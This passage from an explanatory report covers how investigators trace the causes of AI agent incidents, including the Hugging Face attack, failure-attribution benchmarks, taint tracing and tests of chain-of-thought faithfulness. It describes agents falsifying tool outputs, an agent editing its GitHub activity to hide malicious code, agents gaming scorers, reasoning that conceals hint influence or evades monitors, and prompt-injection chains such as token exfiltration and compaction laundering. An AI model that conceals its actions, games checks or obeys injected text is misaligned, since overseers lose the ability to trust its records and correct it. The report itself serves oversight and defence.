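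Even when the output was falsified with the most advanced technique, the agent saw only the output that the transcript contains. The transcript is therefore still a good record of what the model read, and investigators can use it to study which text influenced the next step, but it is no longer a reliable record of what the agent did. A hash-chained log would not help, because the output was already false when the logging program received it.

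To establish what happened, investigators need a record that the agent could not alter or delete. The wholesaler in the invoice case could compare its agent's payment call with the bank's record of the transfer. After the July attack, Hugging Face analyzed its own evidence and counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

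But an agent may be able to alter outside records too. The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a test the institute ran in July 2026. An agent running Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a public site for sharing software. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. Anyone who later read only the public page would have seen the edited version.

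AISI discovered the activity when its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It then reviewed all 122 runs of the test with automated scans and expert reading, and found unsanctioned actions in ten. The public page was misleading in this case, but the institute's own records showed what the agent had done. In the Hugging Face case, the transcripts themselves contained false entries. Investigators are safer when they have at least two records and the agent could not have altered all of them. METR argued in October 2026 that companies should treat their tools for observing agents as critical security infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence.

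### Using AI agents to read the record

Most of the Hugging Face transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so three people could not have read them in six days. The researchers delegated most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, often in large nested teams. The work used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol.

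For each type of behavior, such as deceiving people or attacking Hugging Face, Sol went through every transcript, listed the relevant entries and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another AI agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, and wrote up its conclusions. The researchers ran twelve of these searches over the full set.

The AI analysts made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early figure, which the researchers did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one run, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and gave it an innocent-looking description. The AI analyst's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive.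 When the researchers had a second AI agent review the case, it suggested the first account might have made the behavior sound too concerning.

The researchers could check only part of this work. They read many board messages and selected passages of transcripts, spot-checked the AI agents' claims and questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. Some checks caught errors. One search produced ten supposed cases of agents considering whether to alert a human, and only three to six were genuine. But the AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the researchers did not have time to read much of what some searches produced.

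Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that Sol had misled them on purpose. They did not catch it in any specific lie, but they aren't confident they would have noticed one. The other model they mention using, GPT-5.6 Terra, belongs to the same family, so comparing the two might not have revealed a bias common to both. The researchers think a competent human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that an inquiry like theirs would have been impossible in the time available without AI.

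Anthropic's tests suggest that an agent's reasoning can mislead an AI reviewer even when the reviewer has no reason to take the agent's side. When Anthropic tested new monitors on its own incidents, the ones that read the chain of thought after a run would have missed the most worrying case. Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitors accepted this. An investigator could guard against this by having one reviewer judge the actions and tool outputs without seeing the reasoning, then comparing that verdict with the verdict of a reviewer who saw it.

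### What the missing model ruled out

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI calls HPIM, short for "highly-persistent internal model". OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, so nobody in the inquiry could query it or run it again. OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers could not use it either.

This limits what the inquiry could establish about causes. AI analysts classified the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. They classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in task solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 25 as following an assignment or a division of labor. These figures count the motives agents expressed, and the researchers did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

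To test whether a message on the board caused an agent to join, investigators would have to re-run the agent with and without the message. Without HPIM, they could not obtain even the baseline rate of joining. The researchers also conclude that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. The transcripts make this plausible, but the researchers could not give HPIM solvable versions of the tasks to see how much the impossibility mattered. GPT-5.6 Sol was available, but its behavior would be weak evidence about HPIM. If OpenAI keeps the encrypted copy of HPIM, a later inquiry could still run these experiments.

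Shortly before the Hugging Face inquiry began, METR set out what outside investigators need. According to The Decoder, the list included the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts or environments, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data. The researchers got nearly complete transcripts and the interviews, but they did not get access to the main model. How the behavior arose in training was outside their scope.

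### How independent the inquiry was

The technology newsletter Platformer points out that OpenAI gave outsiders access voluntarily and did not have to publish this level of detail. A company that grants access voluntarily can refuse it next time, and critics doubt that investigators who depend on such access can be independent.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) responds to Anthropic's plan to give outside evaluators ongoing access. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's own statement that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably exclude it. Most of these objections apply equally to METR's work at OpenAI.

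The investigators acknowledge part of the problem. They took no payment apart from the computing credits, but they write that they knew a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. They also believe that involving outside researchers early is very valuable, and that OpenAI's openness with data and staff time set a strong precedent.

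Their inquiry supports both views. The outside researchers showed that the first sets of transcripts covered only a minority of the attack, and OpenAI responded by supplying far more data. The researchers found the falsified tool calls only on their third visit, so without that exchange the public would probably not have learned about them from this report. But OpenAI supplied every dataset and excluded some of the most important questions. The inquiry's lack of independence is therefore more a reason to worry about what it left out than to doubt the figures it published.

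OpenAI published a 37-page account on the same day as the researchers' 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The researchers had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand and did not check its claims, but OpenAI had drawn on their work. Where the two reports agree, they may therefore be repeating one finding, much as the payment notes in the invoice case repeated the email.

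The terms of access have varied in METR's other recent work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under older terms in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* than those in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Both were risk assessments, not inquiries into an incident.

| Work | Access | Company's control over publication |
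|---|---|---|
| Wijk and colleagues, at OpenAI | Six days on site, about 1,300 transcripts, staff interviews, no use of the main model | Could redact non-public information except the general scope and terms |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, on Anthropic's risk report | The company's internal report only | Could veto publication or redact any part, but redacted nothing |
| METR, on AI research at Anthropic | What METR calls "high-access" | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on it |

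More access did not always let the public see more of the evidence. In the October assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Readers could see METR's main conclusions about risk but could not check much of the reasoning behind them.

Anthropic has signed an agreement that gives METR eight weeks to examine the four Claude incidents, and the two sides can extend this period. METR may examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces more general "employee-like access" for a METR team and states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

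## Finding the step where the run went wrong

A long run has too many steps for investigators to test each one by experiment. Continuing a 100-step run 20 times from every step would take 2,000 continuations, each with its own tool calls. Investigators first narrow the record to a few suspect steps, by reading it or analyzing it with software. They can't simply pick the step where the damage shows, because an early bad decision can make an agent fail silently, with consequences that appear only many steps later (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, 2026).

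### The Who&When benchmark

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) began the systematic measurement of this task with a benchmark called Who&When. The benchmark contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems answering questions that often need web searches and file reading. In 126 of the runs, which have at most ten steps each, an algorithm had assembled the team of agents. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system, and the longest has 130 steps.

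The benchmark defines the decisive step through a thought experiment. Take a step where an agent made a mistake, replace it with the correct action, leave everything before it unchanged and adjust the later steps so that they are correct too. If the task now succeeds, the mistake was decisive. When a run has several decisive mistakes, the earliest one counts:

decisive step = the smallest t such that the run failed and correcting step t makes it succeed

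Three experts applied this definition by reading the logs, which took about 84 hours in total. Each was unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels, and they settled those by discussion. A label therefore records what the experts agreed would have happened, not the result of an experiment.

### Using a language model as the judge

Zhang and colleagues then gave the same job to GPT-4o, using three procedures. In the first, the model read the whole log at once and named the responsible agent and the step. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first step it considered a mistake. In the third, it judged which half of the log contained the mistake, then repeated this on the chosen half until a single step remained.

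Reading the whole run at once was the most accurate way to find the responsible agent, at 53.5%, while reading step by step was the most accurate way to find the exact step, at only 14.2%. Random guessing would have found the exact step about 11.6% of the time. The accuracy figures are averages over short and long runs, with and without the task's correct answer. In runs of more than 90 steps, all three procedures had close to zero accuracy at finding the exact step.

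Results have improved a lot since then, partly because the models are better. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports results for the old step-by-step procedure with Opus-5, a newer Anthropic model, and for its own method, which uses a graph of influences within the run. The table also includes *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which works backward from a user's complaint.

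| Method and model | Exact step, short runs | Exact step, long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.06% | 4.16% |
| Step by step, GPT-4o (2025) | 15.31–25.51% | 7.02–8.77% |
| Step by step, Opus-5 | 42.40% | 25.86% |
| Influence graph, Opus-5 | 55.20% | 29.31% |
| SIRCA, Gemini-3.8-Flash | 51.59% | 25.86% |
| SIRCA, Kimi-K3 | 39.68% | 31.03% |

With only 58 long runs, the difference between 29.31% and 31.03% is one run. Jiang and colleagues tested five recent models and found no clear link between a model's general ability and its accuracy at this task. Gemini-3.8-Flash, for example, had the best score of the five on short runs and the second worst on long ones.

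Some newer methods mainly reduce the computation needed. *CoLFA* (2026) traces the handoffs between agents backward from the final result, so the judge reads less irrelevant history. On Who&When and LongRCA, a benchmark of long runs, it was slightly more accurate than the best competing method and used 66 to 90% fewer tokens.

Investigators who only need a shortlist of steps can accept an answer that is one step off, but judges often miss by more than that on long runs. When Jiang and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was within one step of the label, the best result on these runs was 41.38%. A judge's answer is a reasonable place to start reading, but investigators of long runs who tested only that step and the ones next to it would usually miss the labelled step.

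### What a correct label means

Human annotators agree fairly well when they have a clear definition. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. *TrajAudit* (2026), which studies coding agents, reports a kappa of 0.78 for the earliest decisive step. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 0.89 on 30 runs that three people labelled independently.

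But annotators can agree on a label without having found the cause. The definition in Who&When assumes that everything goes well after the correction, but a real agent might repeat the mistake two steps later. It might also have recovered from the original mistake without help. Barke and colleagues describe a Who&When run in which the system recovered from the labelled error by switching from its web agent to its file agent. The run became unrecoverable only later, when the system invented a file path. They label the first unrecoverable failure instead.

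To test a sample of its labels, *TrajAudit* had annotators write a corrected version of the labelled step in 30 runs and let the agent continue from there. The paper treats the results as evidence that the labelled steps lie on a causal path to the failure, but not as proof that they are the only cause.

In the invoice case, the agent could have had staff phone the supplier after it read the email, after it found the payment notes or just before it paid, and any of these calls would probably have prevented the loss. Annotators who agree on all the facts might therefore still disagree about which step was decisive. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) addresses this kind of ambiguity by collecting several experts' judgments and reasons for each run.

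A decisive step is also always something an agent did or failed to do, so labelling it narrows the search for a cause in the context but doesn't complete it. If everyone agrees that the agent went wrong when it decided that nobody needed to phone, they still don't know whether the email, the notes or both led to that decision.

### Silent failures and misleading scores

A silent failure is a run in which the agent misses its goal without causing an error or a crash. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) examines such failures in simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. Naagarajan and Streif replayed each failed run to find the earliest change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer reach the goal. Only 66 of 596 failures, or 11.1%, had such a change. In the rest, the goal was still reachable, but the agent had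 stopped too early.

By convention, the label for these omissions marks the point where the agent gave up, which is near the end of the run. In Naagarajan and Streif's tests, a rule that always picks the last step, without reading the run, was therefore right 67 to 96% of the time. The same rule did little better than chance on failures with a step that replay could confirm. Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule that doesn't read the run. By that measure, the methods they tested gained nothing on runs where the agent gave up, though several published systems kept a clear advantage on other data.

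Language models can also be poor at noticing silent failures. When Naagarajan and Streif asked a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model whether each run had failed, it labeled 99% of them as failures, including most of the successful ones. In their data, a successful run could end with the same polite handoff to a human as a failed one, and only the database showed the difference.

Other benchmarks create their failures deliberately. Who&When Pro, as *ReCast* (2026) describes it, inserts one error into a successful run and keeps the result only if the run then fails. The labels on its 12,326 failed runs therefore rest on an actual change of outcome. But inserted errors can be easier to recognize than natural ones. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in Who&When Pro that give the inserted errors away. It also found that in AFTraj, which mixes inserted and natural errors, a classifier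 reading one turn at a time tied with GPT-4.1 overall, but only because it did better on the inserted errors. It did worse on the natural ones, which investigators usually face.

Labels are unnecessary if researchers can test each diagnosis directly. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, do this in a simulated office for an online shop. A model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The researchers restore the simulation to that point, make the replacement and let the original agent continue five times. They also do this with the agent's original action, as a placebo, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try without help:

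causal repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

If four of five runs succeed with the replacement action and one of five succeeds with the original, the score is +60 points. Grok 4.7 scored highest of 13 models, averaging +51.3 points on 62 failures, but the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably. There were five failures that no model repaired. When the researchers forced a strong model to change only the last step, its score fell by 17.1 points.

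These scores are more encouraging than the step accuracies on Who&When, but they measure something different. Canale and Soulis give credit for any effective repair, even one that comes well after the original cause. If the agent were told just before the payment to phone the supplier, that repair would score full marks without showing why the agent had decided not to phone.

### Checking each step against rules

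A judge that reads a long log may overlook the line that matters. AgentRx, a system from Barke and colleagues, gives the judge a list of specific violations to work from. It first converts the logs into a common format. A language model then writes constraints, basing some on the tool descriptions and any written policy, and others on the task and the steps so far.

Each constraint has a guard, which determines when it applies, and an assertion, which must then be true. In one run, an agent looked up a product and told the customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx wrote a constraint that counted the options in the tool's reply, and the count didn't match the agent's number. A program checks assertions about structured data, such as numbers and required fields, and a language model checks the others. AgentRx lists every violation with its evidence. A judge then reads the list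 together with the run and picks the first step whose violations are enough to explain the failure. The judge may overrule a violation that the rest of the run contradicts.

Barke and colleagues tested the system with GPT-5 on 170 failed runs they had labelled by hand. The last column shows the best of several settings for each type of run.

| Type of run | Number of runs | Median steps | Exact step, judge alone | Exact step, AgentRx |
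|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop customer service | 39 | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud incident handling | 42 | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Web and file tasks (Magentic-One) | 44 | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Mixed runs from earlier benchmarks | 45 | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The gain was largest on the shop tasks, which came with a written policy. AgentRx's cheaper configuration, which writes all its constraints at once, cost about $0.18 per run, compared with $0.05 for the judge alone.

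A real violation can still point to the wrong step. In one Magentic-One run, the coordinating agent planned its work on the false assumption that it had downloaded a PDF. Much later, at step 51, a safety filter blocked a request. AgentRx focused on the block, which was easy to detect but was only a later symptom. In another case, a query failed because a server was unavailable, but most of the constraints concerned how the agent had written the query, so the evidence pointed to the wrong kind of error.

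AgentRx could go wrong in the same way on the invoice case. The company's rule is easy to turn into a constraint that any payment into a new account must come after a recorded phone call to the supplier. This would catch the missing call, which a search for visible errors might miss. But the violation would appear at the payment, after the agent had decided that no call was necessary. To flag the decision itself, AgentRx would need another constraint, such as that two sources with the same wording do not count as independent confirmation.

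### Working back from a complaint

SIRCA starts from a user's complaint. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a user asks why the agent used a value of 40 when the configuration says 42. The system checks that the complaint it has identified matches text in the record, then looks for earlier steps that share words, numbers, file names or tools with the complaint. A language model adds other candidate steps from the early, middle and late parts of the run.

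The model then assigns each candidate a role. The step where the agent assumed 40 without checking is the origin of the error. A later step that used 40 in a calculation propagated the error, and the step that showed the user the result only made it visible. Other roles cover errors that the agent later corrected and necessary actions that it never took, such as the phone call in the invoice case.

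SIRCA connects the candidates in a graph and gives each link a weight between 0 and 1 for how strongly the error seems to pass along it. The strength of a path from a candidate to the complaint is the geometric mean of its weights:

path strength = (w₁ × w₂ × … × wₙ)^(1/n)

A path with two links of 0.9 and 0.4 has a strength of 0.6. If several paths lead from a candidate to the complaint, SIRCA uses the strongest.

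In the last stage, the model proposes up to four repairs. SIRCA deletes the repaired steps from the graph and gives priority to combinations of repairs that remove at least 80% of the total path strength and that the model rates as sufficient to solve the problem. Jiang and colleagues call this a static intervention, but it does not involve re-running the agent. The language model supplies the roles, many of the links and the estimate of whether a repair would work, so the result is a carefully organized opinion about causes.

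The researchers also tested SIRCA on 50 runs from telecommunications work in which users had complained and annotators had marked one or more root causes. SIRCA found at least one root cause in 47.33% of runs and, on average, 36.43% of the root causes in each run. On average, only 19.56% of the steps it named were labelled root causes, compared with about 23% for simpler prompting. For a shortlist, missing nearly two thirds of the labelled causes is a more serious problem than including wrong steps, which later experiments can rule out.

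### Following data back to its point of entry

When investigators suspect an outside attack, they can look for where the malicious material entered. The main technique is taint analysis, which security researchers developed for ordinary software. An analyst marks data from an untrusted source as tainted and follows it through the program to see whether it can reach a sensitive operation, such as a payment.

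*Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) applies this to the source code of agent applications. In one incident, GPT-Researcher, a program that writes research reports, produced a report with false information about a company's share price. An analyst could use the log to rule out an invented answer and manipulated web pages, so the remaining explanation was a poisoned document in the program's knowledge base. But the log recorded general activities, not individual function calls. The code contained 1,895 calls that could have brought in outside data, and using the log to exclude irrelevant ones still left 1,518, which would have taken hours to check by hand.

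Their tool, Origin, adds the missing connection between activities and code. It traces where the result of every such call can flow. It then uses labels that the program's developers supply once to sort the functions into groups, such as those that recall stored information and those that assemble prompts. The analyst first asks whether data can flow from one group to another, and Origin returns a small graph. The analyst then picks two variables from the graph and asks for the exact paths between them. In the GPT-Researcher incident, the paths led to the line that loads knowledge-base documents.

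In each of eight incidents across five applications, the analyst named a single candidate entry point, and it was correct every time. Origin reduced the material to inspect by 64 to 94% compared with the full data-flow graph. It only covers programs whose code fixes the order of activities, not agents that choose their next tool themselves, such as OpenClaw or the wholesaler's office agent.

When an agent chooses its own steps, researchers build the graph from the run instead of the code. *Causal Detection of Multi-Step LLM Agent Attacks* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) presents a system called CausalTrace. In its example, a user asks an agent to add a reaction to an issue on GitLab, a site for software projects. The page contains a hidden instruction to create an access token and send it to an attacker. The agent then takes a series of steps that could each be legitimate on their own: it opens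 the settings, finds the token page, creates a token and sends it.

CausalTrace links two steps in a graph when one used data from the other, trust passed between them, or one made the other possible. It then uses the graph to infer whether the harmful outcome would still have occurred if the injection had been blocked, and searches the graph in both directions to recover the chain from the injection to the harm. Mothukuri and Parizi report that this method recovers a high share of the links in an attack. Because the counterfactual result comes from the graph, a missing or false link can make it wrong. Investigators would still have to rerun the agent without the injection to confirm it.

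Some steps in an attack exchange no data. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which an agent registers an attacker's access key and later clears its own memory. The memory-clearing command takes no input, so a graph of data flows can't connect it to the earlier steps. AgentTracer instead uses the agent's written reasoning to link each decision to the material it was based on. It then compares the action, target and any conditions of each tool call with what the user's request allowed.

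AgentTracer found the step where the injection entered in 94.17% of cases, even with 9,000 harmless tool calls mixed into the logs. That is much more accurate than the judges on Who&When, but finding a planted instruction is easier than finding an honest mistake. AgentTracer also searches only the part of the log between the harmful act and the nearest user request, so it could miss an instruction that the agent had read earlier and stored in memory. It relies on the reasoning the agent wrote down to link steps, so the links are unreliable if that reasoning is.

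### Where the trail breaks

Language models rarely copy text exactly, which makes tainted material hard to follow. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, give three examples:

| What happened | Why simple tracing fails |
|---|---|
| A web page told an agent to put a confidential patient note into a report in polished language | The report shares no exact passage with the page |
| A poisoned search result told an agent to send its findings to an outside address before doing anything else | The result changed which tool the agent used, without its text having to appear in the call |
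| An agent stored a confidential forecast in memory and used it in a report three days later | The log of the later session doesn't show where the forecast came from |

Their system, NeuroTaint, compares meanings as well as words and tracks sources across sessions. If it finds no matching content, it tests whether the action would still occur without the suspect text, a form of ablation. On the researchers' own benchmark of 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint had an F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES, an older system.

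The agent's own software can also erase the record of where text came from. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) studies how open-source coding agents summarize their earlier conversation, a step called compaction. Before summarizing, some of them turn the whole conversation into plain text, with labels such as "user" written into it. An attacker can put a fake label inside a file or web page, and the summary may then present the attacker's text as something the user said. An investigator who had only the summary could wrongly conclude that the user had approved an action. Four of the agents avoided the problem by keeping each message's role separate from its text. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar loss of source information when agents condense what they have read into long-term memory.

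### What a data path proves

A path from an email to a payment shows that material from the email could have reached the payment. This is weak evidence in an agent, because the model receives its whole context with every call. Everything the agent has read that is still in its context has such a path to its next action, including material that made no difference. In the patient-note example, FIDES flags the path from web page to report, but it would also flag any harmless research task that used the same two tools.

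*AgentDrift* (2026), a benchmark of 12,536 runs, includes attacks in which the agent read an injected instruction and resisted it. If the agent had then done something harmful for another reason, a path from that action back to the injection would have suggested the wrong cause.

Matching content is better evidence than a path alone. If the new account number appears in the payment and nowhere in the company's earlier records, the agent almost certainly took it from the email or from the payment notes. The number is the same in both, so the match can't show which copy the agent used. The match also doesn't explain why the agent decided not to make a phone call, since that decision left no copied text to match.

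Data-flow tracing can be more conclusive when it rules out a source than when it implicates one. If the record shows that the agent opened a document only after making a payment, the document can't have influenced the payment, provided the record is complete. If it isn't, the same text could have reached the agent earlier through its memory, a summary or another agent.

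## Reading the agent's reasoning and questioning it afterwards

In the invoice case, a rule check can show that the agent never arranged the phone call, but not why. The agent's own words are the most direct evidence of the reason. It wrote its chain of thought before it paid, so that text could have influenced the payment. If an investigator later asks the agent why it paid, the model rereads the record and writes an explanation to suit the question. Investigators can treat both the chain of thought and the later explanation as testimony, which may be informative and still be wrong.

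The agent reasoned that two sources agreed, so nobody needed to phone. If that was its actual reason for paying, the payment notes were part of the cause. But the agent may have decided to pay as soon as it read the email, and without the notes it might have given a different reason.

### How researchers test whether reasoning is faithful

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer or action. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful, each of which needs its own test.

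| Failure | What the written reasoning is | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc rationalization | A justification for an answer the model had already settled on | Plant a cue that changes the answer, and see whether the reasoning mentions it |
| Scaffolding | Text the model has to write to reach its answer, but whose words don't reflect the computation | Alter the reasoning and see whether performance falls as expected |
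| Steganography | Ordinary-looking text whose exact wording carries hidden information | Reword it without changing its apparent meaning, and see whether performance falls |

The planted cue, usually called a hint, is the closest to an investigator's problem, because it tests whether the reasoning reveals the influence of something in the context. Researchers first ask a question without the hint. They then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, they count the hint as an influence and check whether the reasoning mentions it:

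faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

A model can also switch to C by chance, in which case the hint had no influence for the model to mention. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, reduces this problem by using only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint. The questions are also open-ended, so the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer.

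### What the hint tests found

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) added six types of hint to multiple-choice exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The researchers also trained models in settings that rewarded using hints. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

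*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports a similar effect in arithmetic problems where 75% of the training hints were correct. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, taught the model to follow the hint without saying so. Four changes to the training made it disclose the hint much more often, so its earlier failure to disclose the hint was at least partly due to how it was trained.

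In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight models and got rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Model size explained little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier result, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit or the grading was more lenient.

The grading method matters a great deal. Young mainly used a Claude model to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method searched for telltale words, such as "professor", and passed unclear cases to a panel of three models.

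| What the hint told the model | Claude grader | Word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the answer key without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |

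The expert hint had the largest gap. Reasoning that names the professor but presents the answer as independently reached would pass the word search, even though it conceals the hint's influence. The 35.5% may also be too low because Young ran each question only once without a hint, so some answers may have changed by chance. Hints about an earlier conversation changed the answer in only 650 of 5,976 runs. If chance alone moved 2% of answers to the hinted option, the hint did not cause about 120 of those 650 changes, and the reasoning in those runs had no influence to disclose.

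These rates determine how much an investigator can infer from silence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an email influenced an action, and the reasoning doesn't mention the email. If the model mentions real influences at a rate f and never mentions false ones, the chance becomes:

P(influence | silence) = (1 − f) / (2 − f)

The chance falls only to 43% at a rate of 25%, but to 9% at a rate of 89.9%. Both rates come from exam questions, so an investigator would need to measure f for the same model on tasks like the one under investigation.

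Reasoning can also be unfaithful when nobody has planted anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions on ordinary questions, such as a model defending the same answer to two questions that logically need opposite answers. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely so.

The most detailed results on a recent model are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI gave Astra a task and then asked a second model, the monitor, about Astra's behavior, such as whether a planted hint had changed Astra's answer. Monitors that read only Astra's chain of thought did worse than they had with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra wrote shorter reasoning, and sometimes almost none. In two sets of tasks, the gap remained even when the reasoning was long. In those tasks, a planted change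 shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale".

In one of those two sets, which used health questions, Astra cited the planted material in its final answers more often than Sol did. This is an exception to Young's finding that models mention hints far more often in their reasoning (about 87.5%, by a rough word count) than in their answers (about 28.6%). Investigators should therefore read both the reasoning and the final answers.

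### When the reasoning deserves more trust

If a model can't do a task without writing out the steps, the text must contain at least part of its reasoning. An agent that must combine ten documents to plan an attack will probably leave some of the plan in its reasoning text. OpenAI's tests of Astra support this. Astra could sometimes hide its intentions when told to, but it didn't seem able to conceal the reasoning for a task that required written steps. OpenAI also found no sign that it could hide such reasoning inside unrelated text.

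But the argument covers fewer tasks as models improve. With its reasoning switched off, Astra could do far more than earlier models. AISI suggested that the length of task it can handle this way, measured by how long the task takes a person, may have grown about tenfold. Deciding not to make a phone call is easy enough for a model to do without writing anything down, so the argument supports the invoice agent's stated reason less than it would support a complicated plan.

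Evidence on the length of reasoning is mixed. OpenAI found that monitors generally do better when a given model writes more reasoning. Earlier, Chen, Benton and colleagues found that unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer, and Young found no consistent relationship across models. These studies made different comparisons, so length alone is a poor guide to whether a particular chain of thought is faithful.

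Some newer models also have more control over what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one example, Astra was told to identify an official known as the "masked man on the white horse" while thinking about something else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 calls the model's skill at controlling its reasoning weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. According to Davies and Bearman, however, Google DeepMind found no increase in this kind of control in Gemini 4 Argon after allowing for length.

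A model that can write misleading reasoning may not have done so in a given run. Investigators have more reason for concern if the agent's instructions told it how to reason, or if it had read that someone was monitoring its reasoning. In one of OpenAI's tests, telling Astra about a monitor made it shorten its chain of thought disproportionately.

Even candid reasoning may describe a violation in mild terms. When Astra got around a restriction in a coding test, it often called the workaround normal modularization (dividing code into parts). GPT-5.6 Sol more often wrote that it was bypassing the constraint. OpenAI doesn't treat Astra's wording as proof of deliberate concealment, but an investigator who searched only for words like "bypass" would find a smaller share of Astra's violations than of Sol's.

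### When only a summary is available

Many investigators never see the original reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that AI companies offer, describes what customers could get in May 2026:

| Provider | What customers could see |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | A summary and a count of the reasoning tokens, but not the original text |
| Anthropic | The full text, a summary written by a model, or nothing, depending on the model and settings; nothing by default for the Fable and Mythos models |
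| Google | Reasoning displayed in its web console, with less clear access to the original text through the API |

A company that leaves Anthropic's default in place may therefore have no readable reasoning in its log, and changing the setting after an incident won't add it to old entries. Developers have reason to withhold the reasoning, since competitors could use it to train their own models and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

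If a summary of the agent's reasoning doesn't mention the email, an investigator can't tell whether the agent never wrote about it or the summarizer left it out. The summarizer may also have replaced the agent's exact words with milder or clearer ones. A summary can't be used for paraphrasing tests either, because the summarizer has already reworded the text. The reasoning's token count helps somewhat, since a count near zero indicates that the agent acted with almost no written reasoning.

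The missing text can matter for judging what the agent understood. AISI tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises and found that it often asked the user for permission to take certain actions. In 27% of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, and in some of these its original reasoning recognized that the messages were automated. With only the action log, an investigator could not rule out that the agent had mistaken an automated reply for consent.

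Davies and Bearman recommend that developers let qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers, read models' unsummarized reasoning. Some developers already do so under agreed terms, but not for every model. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, could read Astra's reasoning for two days of a three-day test. It could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's, so it compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5 on how often each model wrote that it was being tested.

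### Asking the agent afterwards

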